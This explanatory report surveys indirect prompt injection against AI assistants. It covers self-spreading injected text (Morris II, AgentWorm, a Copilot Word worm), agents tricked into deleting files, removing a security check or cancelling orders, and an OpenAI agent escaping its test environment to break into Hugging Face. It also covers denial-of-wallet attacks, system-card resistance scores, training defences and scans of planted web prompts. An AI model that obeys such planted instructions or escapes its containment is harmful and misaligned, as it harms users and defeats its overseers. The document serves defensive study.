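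The researchers also passed the text through 20 assistants in a row. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text kept copying itself and doing its harmful task nearly every time. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64 percent, a loss of about 2 percent per step if the losses were even. Both models are long out of date, and Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes the study as a laboratory demonstration.

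Whether such a message would spread widely or die out depends on how many new assistants each affected one takes over. As a rough estimate:

R = m × a × s

Here m is the number of different people an affected assistant writes to, a is the share of them whose assistants read their mail and could be fooled, and s is the chance that one message takes over such an assistant. In the Morris II configuration, m is 20 and s is 0.2. With those values, if a tenth of the recipients had a susceptible assistant, R would be 0.4 and the outbreak would soon fade. If half of them did, R would be 2, the number of newly affected assistants would double each round, and the tenth round alone would add about a thousand. For these values of m and s, the outbreak grows whenever a is above one quarter.

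The security writer Daniel Miessler makes a similar argument about adoption in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*. He suggests that attackers may already be collecting targets and waiting until most people have an AI reading their messages, which he expects in late 2026 or early 2027. The arithmetic supports his point that adoption matters, but it doesn't support a date, because s depends on how well current models resist, and more people using assistants doesn't raise a if those assistants are harder to fool. A few large companies also run most of the popular assistants, so one fix could lower s for millions of people at once.

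Researchers have since moved from purpose-built test assistants to software that people use. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes text that spread between agents running on the personal assistant OpenClaw, and it dismisses earlier tests as run in "toy sandboxes". The text took over the files that configure an agent, which gave it the authority of the system prompt and use of all the agent's tools. Another demonstration, AgentHopper, spread between coding assistants through shared code collections. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the work to text that spreads between different agent platforms, again in a controlled environment.

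OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its models so that it can train against them. In June 2026, without a person designing it, GPT-Red produced text that got a simulated agent both to do something harmful and to repeat the text where others could read it. One agent, asked to answer an email, sent a reply that carried the planted text to the next reader. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the finding on 25 September.

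The email and file tests used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a test with workplace messages used the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools. Cross also points out that the published examples show one agent repeating the text, not a chain of agents passing it on. The examples therefore show that the first step of spreading can happen, but R is still unknown. OpenAI is now training its models to resist this kind of copying.

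### The Word documents

The published case closest to everyday work comes from the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy, who showed that instructions planted in a Word document could spread to other documents through Microsoft's Copilot. When someone uses the document as source material, Copilot treats the planted text as part of the request, changes figures in the new document and copies the instructions into it. The new document can then affect the next one, even if nobody opens the original again.

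Formatting hides the instructions from a person reading the document. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that Word removes this formatting before passing the text to Copilot, so the model receives the instructions as plain text. Måløy reported this to Microsoft in March 2026 and disclosed it on 28 July, 144 days later, without publishing the exact text.

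The attack still worked after a patch and a change of model, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Microsoft had fixed most of the Copilot leaks by closing the route through which the data left, but this attack had no such route because the document never contacts an outside server. The attack relies on Copilot copying text from a source into a draft, which is what people use Copilot for. Willison (2026) was not surprised that Microsoft had found no fix for the whole class of attack.

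Spreading this way is slow because somebody has to reuse an affected document with Copilot to make each new copy. But colleagues often send each other reports and templates, and they have more reason to trust a colleague's file than a stranger's email. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) gives the example of a tampered market analysis from the internet that alters the numbers in a company's financial report. The analyst who wrote the report would then pass on false figures under their own name.

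Måløy demonstrated the attack on a commercial product, but the coverage describes no outbreak. The same is true of the other self-copying texts. These texts differ from the worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which is an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in other computers and copies itself onto them. That worm could attack a computer whose owner had never used an assistant, whereas self-copying text does nothing until somebody's assistant reads it.

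### Actions nobody asked for

Prompt injection can cause an unwanted action only if the assistant reads a stranger's text and has a tool that can change something. The assistant does not need access to private data, so one that passes every test for leaks may still delete its user's files.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a browser agent that clicks and types as its user would. Such an agent can use any site where the user is logged in, so there is no short list of what it can change. The actions OpenAI tests its models against include making fraudulent payments and turning off two-factor login, according to The Hacker News (2026).

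Three published cases show the range:

| Case | What the assistant did | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations, 2025 | Operated smart-home devices and started covert video through Zoom | Researchers' demonstration on Google's assistant |
| Vending machine, 2026 | Changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders | OpenAI's test on a machine in its own office |
| Files and code, 2026 | Deleted a folder of reports, and removed a security check from a program's build instructions | OpenAI's simulation |

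All three cases are demonstrations. The calendar case, described in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, is the only one in which the assistant affected things in someone's home. Anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them an invitation, and the assistant reads it when the person asks about the day ahead. The user had given one assistant the jobs of reading the calendar and operating the house, and the boundary between those jobs failed.

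The vending machine case comes closest to a real loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red manipulated the AI that ran a real vending machine. Orders disappeared, so a few customers presumably went without what they had ordered. The case also shows that an unwanted action can harm people who don't use the assistant themselves and may not know that an AI is involved.

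The simulated removal of a security check would have been the most serious of the three in real life. Removing a check is quick and breaks nothing visible, but every later version of the program would then ship without it. The developers might learn of the removal only when a flaw that the check would have caught reached their customers.

*APort Vault* (2026) invited the public to talk an AI-run bank into transferring money between March and August 2026, with a prize pool of $6,500. People made 4,371 attempts in 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them in the first week. This was direct injection, because contestants spoke to the agent themselves. They had permission to attack and the money was on offer, so the results aren't evidence of theft.

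A model can refuse to request a transfer, or a separate check between the model and the payment tool can block it. *APort Vault* argues that nearly all published measurements concern the model's refusals, and the study is useful because it was designed to compare them with a separate check. The researchers replayed the contestants' messages to 14 models from eight companies, with and without the check, under five levels of policy. They had proposed the standard behind the check, so they have an interest in how it performs. But the contestants stood to win money, which makes their attempts more realistic than attacks that researchers write for their own tests.

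An agent can also take harmful actions without any planted text. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Cross distinguishes this case from the self-copying emails because no outsider's text steered the agents. A filter for planted instructions would not have stopped the agents, although limits on what they could reach might have.

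### Loss of service and runaway costs

Luo and colleagues define this harm for research agents as being drawn into endless loops or into computing costs far beyond what the task needs. The planted text only has to keep the agent working or stop it from doing its job, so the attack doesn't require private data or a tool that changes anything. Greshake and colleagues, for example, made Bing Chat time out by giving it busywork.

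Costs can grow faster than the number of steps. Many agents reread everything in the context window before each step, including the results of all the earlier ones. If every step adds t tokens, the total that the model has to read over n steps is

t × n(n + 1) / 2

Ten steps come to 55t and a hundred to 5,050t, so the longer run costs about 92 times as much. A real bill would grow more slowly, because providers often charge less for text the model has already processed and the context window eventually fills up. Even so, an agent that retries a failing search all night could cost its owner far more than the answer was worth.

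The attacker gains nothing directly from this, which may be why researchers have studied it less than theft or false recommendations. The main measurement comes from *Agent-Fence*, in which Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent designs on the same open model, Qwen2.5-32B. They gave each design research tasks based on 91 quiz questions and applied 14 classes of attack gradually over a conversation. "Denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which the attacker tries to run up the owner's costs, had the highest average failure rate, at 62 percent. Ordinary direct and indirect prompt injection stayed below 20 percent.

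These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. An agent failed if it broke any of five rules, such as exceeding its budget, using a tool it had no permission for or adopting a goal from untrusted text, so the 62 percent is not the share of runs that ended in a large bill. Puppala and colleagues don't report how much money any run cost. The attacks could also arrive in the user's own messages, so the rate doesn't measure only harm by strangers.

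The paper's numbers also conflict. The researchers call a design clearly exposed to an attack if it fails in at least 30 percent of runs. A summary table marks only three of the eight designs as clearly exposed to denial-of-wallet. If the other five failed less often than that threshold, the average could not exceed about 56 percent, even if the three exposed designs failed every time. The same table marks all eight designs as clearly exposed to direct prompt injection, which is inconsistent with an average below 20 percent. The researchers may have averaged over different sets of designs for different attacks, but they don't explain the discrepancies.

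The comparison between settings is more believable because it changes one thing at a time. Loosening the limits raised the denial-of-wallet failure rate from 58 to 81 percent. Preventing agents from retrying lowered the rate significantly, though the paper gives no figure. Puppala and colleagues conclude that limits on budgets and retries can fix much of this problem, whereas the same limits did little against poisoned sources. Preventing the agent from saving to memory helped more against those sources, reducing failures by up to 35 percent.

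A developer can therefore limit the damage fairly easily by setting a maximum number of steps or a maximum spend. But the task still fails when the agent reaches that limit, so an attacker who can make this happen every morning still deprives the user of the service. A cap on a shared account could also stop everyone else's work. Willison nevertheless argued in the title of an October 2026 article for "default hard budget caps on pretty much everything".

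There is much less evidence about blocked sources. In 2023, Bing Chat could be made to avoid a newspaper, but no later study in this area has measured how often planted text stops an assistant from using a particular site. Users would probably not notice the missing source, since an answer drawn from nine sources looks much like one drawn from ten.

### How the four compare

| | How long it lasts | Whom it can reach | Whether the victim can notice |
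|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction | Until someone deletes the entry | One user per saved entry, but one button can reach every visitor to a site | By checking the memory list, though answers may look normal |
| Self-copying text | While any copy remains in use | Anyone who receives an affected message or file and uses a susceptible assistant | With difficulty, since copies come from people they know |
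| Unwanted action | Seconds to carry out, then until someone reverses it | The user and anyone who relies on what changed | Often, but only afterwards |
| Loss of service | Until the task ends or reaches a limit | The user, and whoever pays | Usually, from the delay or the bill |

People are likely to investigate a missing folder or a large bill, so these harms tend to end sooner than a biased preference that nobody has a reason to look for. The removed security check is an exception because, although it is an unwanted action, it can go unnoticed for as long as a stored instruction.

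These harms are harder to undo when they combine. *AgentWorm* shows that text can both spread between agents and persist in an agent's configuration, so cleaning one agent isn't enough if another can pass the text back. Similarly, in the Word case, an administrator could delete the original document and still have affected copies in shared folders, in email attachments and on the computers of customers who received a report. Cross observes that recovering from widespread changes to files is a different problem from recovering a single account. Resetting a password takes minutes, but to correct the reports, someone would have to work out when the first copy arrived and then compare each altered report with figures from before that date.

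## How well models resist planted instructions

Current models ignore almost every planted instruction in some tests and follow more than half of them in others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports both results. On a fixed collection of known attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. When the attacks came from a program that had practised on the test's own scenarios, 56.87 percent of attempts succeeded. Training has made models much harder to fool with familiar tricks, but it can't rule out new ones that work.

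### How developers train models to resist

OpenAI's ranking of instructions by source goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues. They split ordinary requests into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. For example, the developer's message might ask for a poem and the user's message for Spanish, and the model learned to write a poem in Spanish. They also wrote examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked text, and the model learned to answer as if the lower-ranked text were absent.

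Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, to ignore every instruction it found in web pages and tool results. The training data also included user instructions that were compatible with the system prompt. These mattered because a model trained only on conflicts might have learned to ignore its users.

Developers can also change how outside text looks. In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed "spotlighting", which needs no training. The application alters the outside text throughout, for example by putting a special mark between words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. Marks throughout the text work better than a single label at the top, because a model may lose track of the label by the end of a long page. In the original tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. Microsoft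 uses it alongside other defences, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

StruQ, published in 2024 by Sizhe Chen and colleagues at Berkeley, combines text markers with model training. The application reserves certain markers for the start of an instruction and the start of outside text, and deletes any copies from the outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers trained models on examples in which the outside text contained a planted instruction and the answer ignored it.

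SecAlign, a follow-up from the same group, also gives the model a wrong answer to avoid. For an input x, the answer y⁺ does what the user asked and y⁻ does what the planted text asked. Training reduces this quantity:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.55. The researchers reported that fewer than 10 percent of attacks succeeded against the small open models of the time, even when the attacks were more sophisticated than those in training.

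The large companies now generate the training attacks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, the automated attacker that also produced the self-copying emails. The model learns to resist these attacks while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI did something similar for its Atlas browser agent in December 2025, releasing a newly trained model after internal testing found a new class of attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Google keeps testing Gemini with attacks that adapt to the defences, as described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), and also employs people to simulate attackers.

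### What the system cards report

Anthropic released version 5.2 of its model in November, so the September scores are not its most recent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for that release, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

The fixed collection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in planting instructions. Contestants try to make agents leak or destroy data, spend money or compromise a system. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of their attacks, favouring those that worked on several models, and spread them over 37 scenarios in which agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen. An attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with fifteen. The success rate was highest in the screen-based scenarios, at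 4.1 percent with fifteen attempts.

For a harder test of coding agents, Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios and ran it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic also tested screen use in 14 scenarios and its browser agent in 110. Some of these tests included probes, detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models were allowed to reason before acting.

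| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| Browsing, with probes and a check on actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5.1's coding scores partly reflect the performance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects misuse for hacking. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came from those. Opus 4.8 must have failed roughly nine times in ten, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to guard against malicious users, but it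 sent requests to a model that was more easily fooled by instructions planted by others. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

That zero doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests that looked most like hacking, because the filter had already removed them. Those requests may have included the most effective attacks.

OpenAI reports that 0.21 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.77 percent. Direct attacks succeed less often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of about 0.05 percent for Sol, and Astra's is 0.01 percent.

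Astra's training also used GPT-Red, so the test may resemble its training. For jailbreaks, OpenAI checked this by taking half its test prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in training, but the card describes no such check for indirect injection. In an outside comparison using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an attacker with fifteen attempts had an 8.5 percent chance of success against Astra and a 27.0 percent chance against Sol. At OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21 percent per attempt, fifteen independent attempts would have only about a 3 percent chance of at least one success, so that rate is a poor guide to how Astra handles other people's attacks.

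In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra used the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions.

Google publishes much less. The technology site VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents up to late May 2026 and found no prompt injection score for the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's card includes one for Gemini 3.7 Flash, based on Gray Swan's collection. Its rate was 9.2 percent with fifteen attempts, the lowest among the models from companies other than Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

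### Why these scores can't be ranked together

The first two rows of Anthropic's table differ on which model is safer. Fable 5.1 failed more than three times as often as Opus 5 against the earlier attacker, but Opus 5 did much worse against the stronger one. Both tests used the same scenarios and number of attempts, and only the attacker changed.

A model's resistance can vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment. In a screen-based environment, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

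The success rate of an attack over many attempts can't be calculated simply from its rate for single attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7 percent of single attempts, 33.6 percent of series of ten and 63 percent of series of a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99 percent. The model probably resists nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fails quickly in others. The success rate also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in only 9.26 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

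Tests can change without being renamed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's collection with fifteen attempts. The September card reports 4.8 percent, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began counting answers from fallback models. The article's headline is based on a browser test in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. In September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of a different set of 110 scenarios, with the safeguards off.

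Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent is far enough below Astra's 8.5 percent that Fable is probably more resistant to the attacks tested. Both figures come from Gray Swan attack collections of nearly the same size, but the comparison is inexact because the collections differ slightly, as do the safeguards that were running. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because the attacks suit those models unusually well and make them look worse.

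Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should always report what an attacker knows and can do, because success rates aren't comparable otherwise. For example, SearchGEO's near-zero success rate for hidden instructions comes from tests in which attackers couldn't practise on the models.

News reports often omit these details. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, says that sophisticated attempts succeed about half the time, but OpenAI's figure was for only one attack, the email about a restructuring.

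### The argument against a guarantee

Many security researchers think that training alone can't remove the problem, however good the scores become. Their argument runs like this:

1. Instructions and outside text reach the model in one stream.
2. The model has to judge from the text itself which parts have authority.
3. Attackers can choose their wording after seeing the defence.
4. So no trained model can guarantee that it will ignore planted instructions.

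*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, uses two very different products to illustrate that models read their instructions and outside text in one stream. Mozilla's Tabstack runs agents on remote servers. When asked to summarise a page, it followed hidden text there and submitted the conversation to an outside form. Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June. Cotypist, which suggests words as people type, was also vulnerable even though it runs entirely on the user's Mac. Text planted in a local document could change its suggestions and make it display the user's login details. It could do less damage because it can't act by itself and the user has to accept each suggestion.

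StruQ and similar methods separate instructions from outside text with markers that outsiders can't forge. The markers show where the outside text begins, but they don't prevent the model from acting on it. The model has only learned, from many examples, to treat text after the marker differently. Brave limits its claim to the current architecture. A future design might carry a trust label through every stage of the model's processing, but it would still need a way to enforce that label.

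A model that knows a passage came from a tool could ignore every instruction in it without judging any of them, as Wallace and colleagues first trained a model to do. But users often want the model to follow such instructions, as when a programmer asks an agent to follow somebody else's installation guide. If an attacker has added a step to the guide, that step has the same source and format as the legitimate ones, so the model has to decide from the content whether it belongs.

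Models don't perfectly apply the labels that mark where a text came from. In research on role confusion, changing only the style of hostile texts made them far less successful, so the models had evidently been judging texts by style as well as by source.

Anthropic makes the best case against assuming that attackers can adapt to the defence. Its coding and screen tests let attackers practise on the exact scenarios and try hundreds of times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. This is a good reason to expect attack success rates below 56.87 percent in ordinary use.

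An attacker can subscribe to a popular assistant, test planted texts on their own account and publish only the one that works. Texts that work on one model sometimes work on others too. The attacks in Anthropic's browser test came from trials on Opus 4.7, and some still worked on newer models when the safeguards were off. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that testers who adapted their attacks to a defence repeatedly broke defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

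The conclusion also assumes that nobody can check every possible text, though people seldom write this down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts ten tokens long, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Even if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For Fable 5.1's 2,826 clean answers, that limit is about 0.1 percent, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

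With that assumption added, the argument is sound for present models, but it doesn't show that success rates must stay high. It would still hold if the rate were one in a billion. It also doesn't apply to CaMeL and FIDES, whose guarantees come from ordinary software that limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

### How low a rate is low enough

If a guarantee isn't available, people have to decide what rate of successful attacks they can accept. One answer is to follow how companies handle phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. Companies train staff, filter the mail and limit what any one account can do, and they accept that some attacks will succeed. Lang reports that OpenAI now treats prompt injection much like such attacks on employees. On this view, a very low success rate combined with limits on damage is good enough for many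 jobs.

Assistants have one advantage over employees in resisting deception, because a company can retrain a model for all its users at once. But thousands of assistants run on the same model, so a text that an attacker has perfected on one copy has a good chance of working on the others. An email that fools one employee may not fool the next, because employees differ.

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, expects that developers may never fully stop prompt injection and advises them to plan for the risk that remains. He thinks a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. PYMNTS describes a 1 percent success rate for attacks in Anthropic's testing as a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), wants defences at every layer of a system, from the model down to the hardware it runs on.

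Low rates add up when many assistants read the same text. Anthropic's card points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If N assistants read a planted page and each has a probability p of following it, the expected number misled is:

Number misled = N × p

At a success rate of 0.2 percent, close to OpenAI's figure for Astra, a page read by 10,000 assistants misleads about 20.

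This calculation assumes that the page reaches all 10,000, that each reads it once, and that a rate measured in a test applies to this page. The last assumption is the weakest. A rate of 0.2 percent is an average over many different attacks, and two very different situations can produce it:

| What the 0.2 percent means | Typical result for one page | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack has a 0.2 percent chance each time an assistant reads it | Usually between 11 and 29 assistants misled | 20 |
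| One attack in 500 always works and the others never do | Nobody misled, or all 10,000 | 20 |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since assistants share models but have different settings and users. The closer it is to the second row, the more an attacker gains by testing texts first and discarding the 499 that fail. The average of 20 would then badly understate the damage from a careful attacker, though it would still be about right for someone who plants the first text they think of.

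The harm also depends on what a misled assistant can do. An attack success rate of 0.2 percent can be tolerable for an assistant that only writes summaries but too risky for one that can make payments.

The same attack success rate can also look tolerable to a person and alarming to their employer. Suppose an assistant reads 20,000 outside texts a year, one in a thousand contains a planted instruction, and 0.2 percent of those instructions succeed. Its user can expect one successful attack every 25 years, while a company with 5,000 such users can expect 200 a year. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the expected number of attacks changes in proportion to it, so a company can't work out its own risk from a system card without also knowing how often its assistants encounter planted instructions.

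## What has been found outside the laboratory

About eight in every million public web pages contain a planted instruction that a keyword search can find. Most of these instructions are jokes, bids for publicity or attempts to keep AI systems away, and models ignore nearly all of them. Security companies have also found pages written to steal money or data, but none of their reports identifies anyone who lost money or data because an assistant followed planted text.

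An instruction planted in text does nothing until a model follows it, and a model can follow one without hurting anybody, for example by adding a joke to a summary. News reports often fail to distinguish between planted instructions, instructions that models followed, and harm to people. Researchers can count planted instructions by searching the web, but evidence that a model followed one, or that somebody was harmed, is mostly in private conversations and company records.

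### How much planted text there is

The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026 by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), taken from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web.

A search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection produced 27,860 matches. The researchers then checked which of these were addressed to an AI system and which were only quoted, for instance in a tutorial. They confirmed 12,075 prompts on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which gives two rates:

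Pages: 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million

Hosts: 285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million

The rate for pages is the better guide to how often an assistant might encounter planted text. Because a site's owner can add one line to hundreds of pages at once, the rate for hosts is the better guide to how many people are planting it. Of the ten wordings found on the most pages, four each appeared on a single host, on between 359 and 548 pages.

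The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers and devices. This brought the total to 15,387 confirmed prompts on 2,042 hosts. They collected only matching pages from these services, so the larger total can't be used to calculate a rate.

People who plant prompts mostly copy one another. The 15,387 prompts reduce to 363 templates, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the prompts. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A filter that recognised a few dozen templates would therefore catch most of this collection. But a search for known phrases naturally finds similar text, so planted prompts in general may be more varied.

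Few of the prompts came from strangers writing on someone else's site. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6 percent of them, and people who supply material to a platform, such as job advertisers, wrote 17.6 percent. Only 1.8 percent were in comments and other user posts, on 127 pages. However, the search would have missed a planted restaurant recommendation like the one in the WARP experiments, which contained no typical injection phrase.

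Planted prompts can stay up for a long time. Among affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained the prompt. That figure overstates how long a typical prompt lasts, because a search on any one date is more likely to find long-lived prompts than short-lived ones. By January 2026, about a third of the prompts found in the main content of pages were gone.

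### What the authors want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the prompts by purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Prompts | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Asking for random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbidding the use of a biography |
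| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Asking a bot to put a giveaway word in a form |
| Changing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 | Setting an unrelated task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Asking for positive reviews only |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 | Asking for the system prompt |

Thirteen prompts, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to extract data. Nine asked only for the system prompt, and the other four asked for secrets.

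Many of the injected instructions were written defensively. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but AI agents don't always obey it, so some owners now address the model directly and forbid it to reuse their work. Some recruitment sites plant instructions to catch applicants who let an AI fill in the form.

A notice that forbids copying may not be prompt injection, because an assistant arguably should respect a page owner's wishes about copying. Users may still lose a little service if the assistant refuses to summarise the page. Khodayari and colleagues don't blame either side and suggest that the web needs a better way for owners to express these preferences.

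Google found a similar mixture when it scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They reported in April 2026 that most of the prompts were pranks, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, or helpful guidance for AI summaries. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one prank that told assistants to tweet like a bird. One deterrent sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

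Google also found a small number of prompts designed to steal data. Some told an AI to collect login details and email them to the prompt's author, SecurityWeek reports. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. Other prompts tried to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed.

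Prompts in the malicious category increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but a single comparison can't show whether the growth will continue.

The meaning of the 32 percent increase also depends on which prompts count as malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists search manipulation and deterrence among the malicious prompts, but Google applies the word only to theft and destruction in its own headings. If the 32 percent refers to only those two, the growth was in a very small part of the total.

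### Whether models follow it

About 70 percent of the prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers (technical notes that a server sends with the page) and comments in the page's code. Others were in the displayed part of the page but concealed, which brings the hidden share to about 87 percent. Just over half of all the prompts were in headers, which never reach an assistant that receives only the page's text.

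To test how well the planted text works, the researchers chose 100 different prompts, each with its source page, and had 13 models summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the planted text | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
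| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models reading plain text, based on only three models and 300 trials. The two closed models followed it in 5 of their 800 trials.

Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. A model can detect from the HTML code that a line is in a comment or that its author made it invisible. After conversion to plain text, the line looks like any other sentence on the page.

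They warn that the low rates for HTML and full responses partly reflect failures, since many of these pages were too long for some models. But leaving out the failed trials would only raise the HTML rate from 1.1 to 1.4 percent, so failures probably don't explain most of the difference. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because conversion to plain text removes headers, and the models would not have received any of the 100 prompts placed there.

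The closed models flagged the planted text in 25.1 percent of trials and the small models in 4.8 percent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

The two sets of results together allow a rough estimate of how often a company's assistants would follow planted instructions. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has an assistant that reads 20,000 web pages a year, the assistants would read 100 million pages in total. At eight planted instructions per million pages, they would encounter about 800. At the rates for HTML and plain text, they would follow between 9 and 31 of these, and most of those would produce nonsense or a refusal.

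The estimate assumes that assistants read pages at random, which they don't. Planted prompts were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an assistant that mostly reads well-known sites would encounter fewer. An assistant that compares products might encounter more, because planted prompts were relatively common on job and shopping sites, even some popular ones. The trials also involved only summaries, so they don't show what an agent with a payment tool would have done.

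### Pages written to steal money or data

Security companies look for the worst cases, so their reports describe more serious attempts than the two scans do. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on a scam page for "military glasses" and twelve other cases. The scam page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Other pages told agents to buy running shoes, print the word "cabbage" five million times, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

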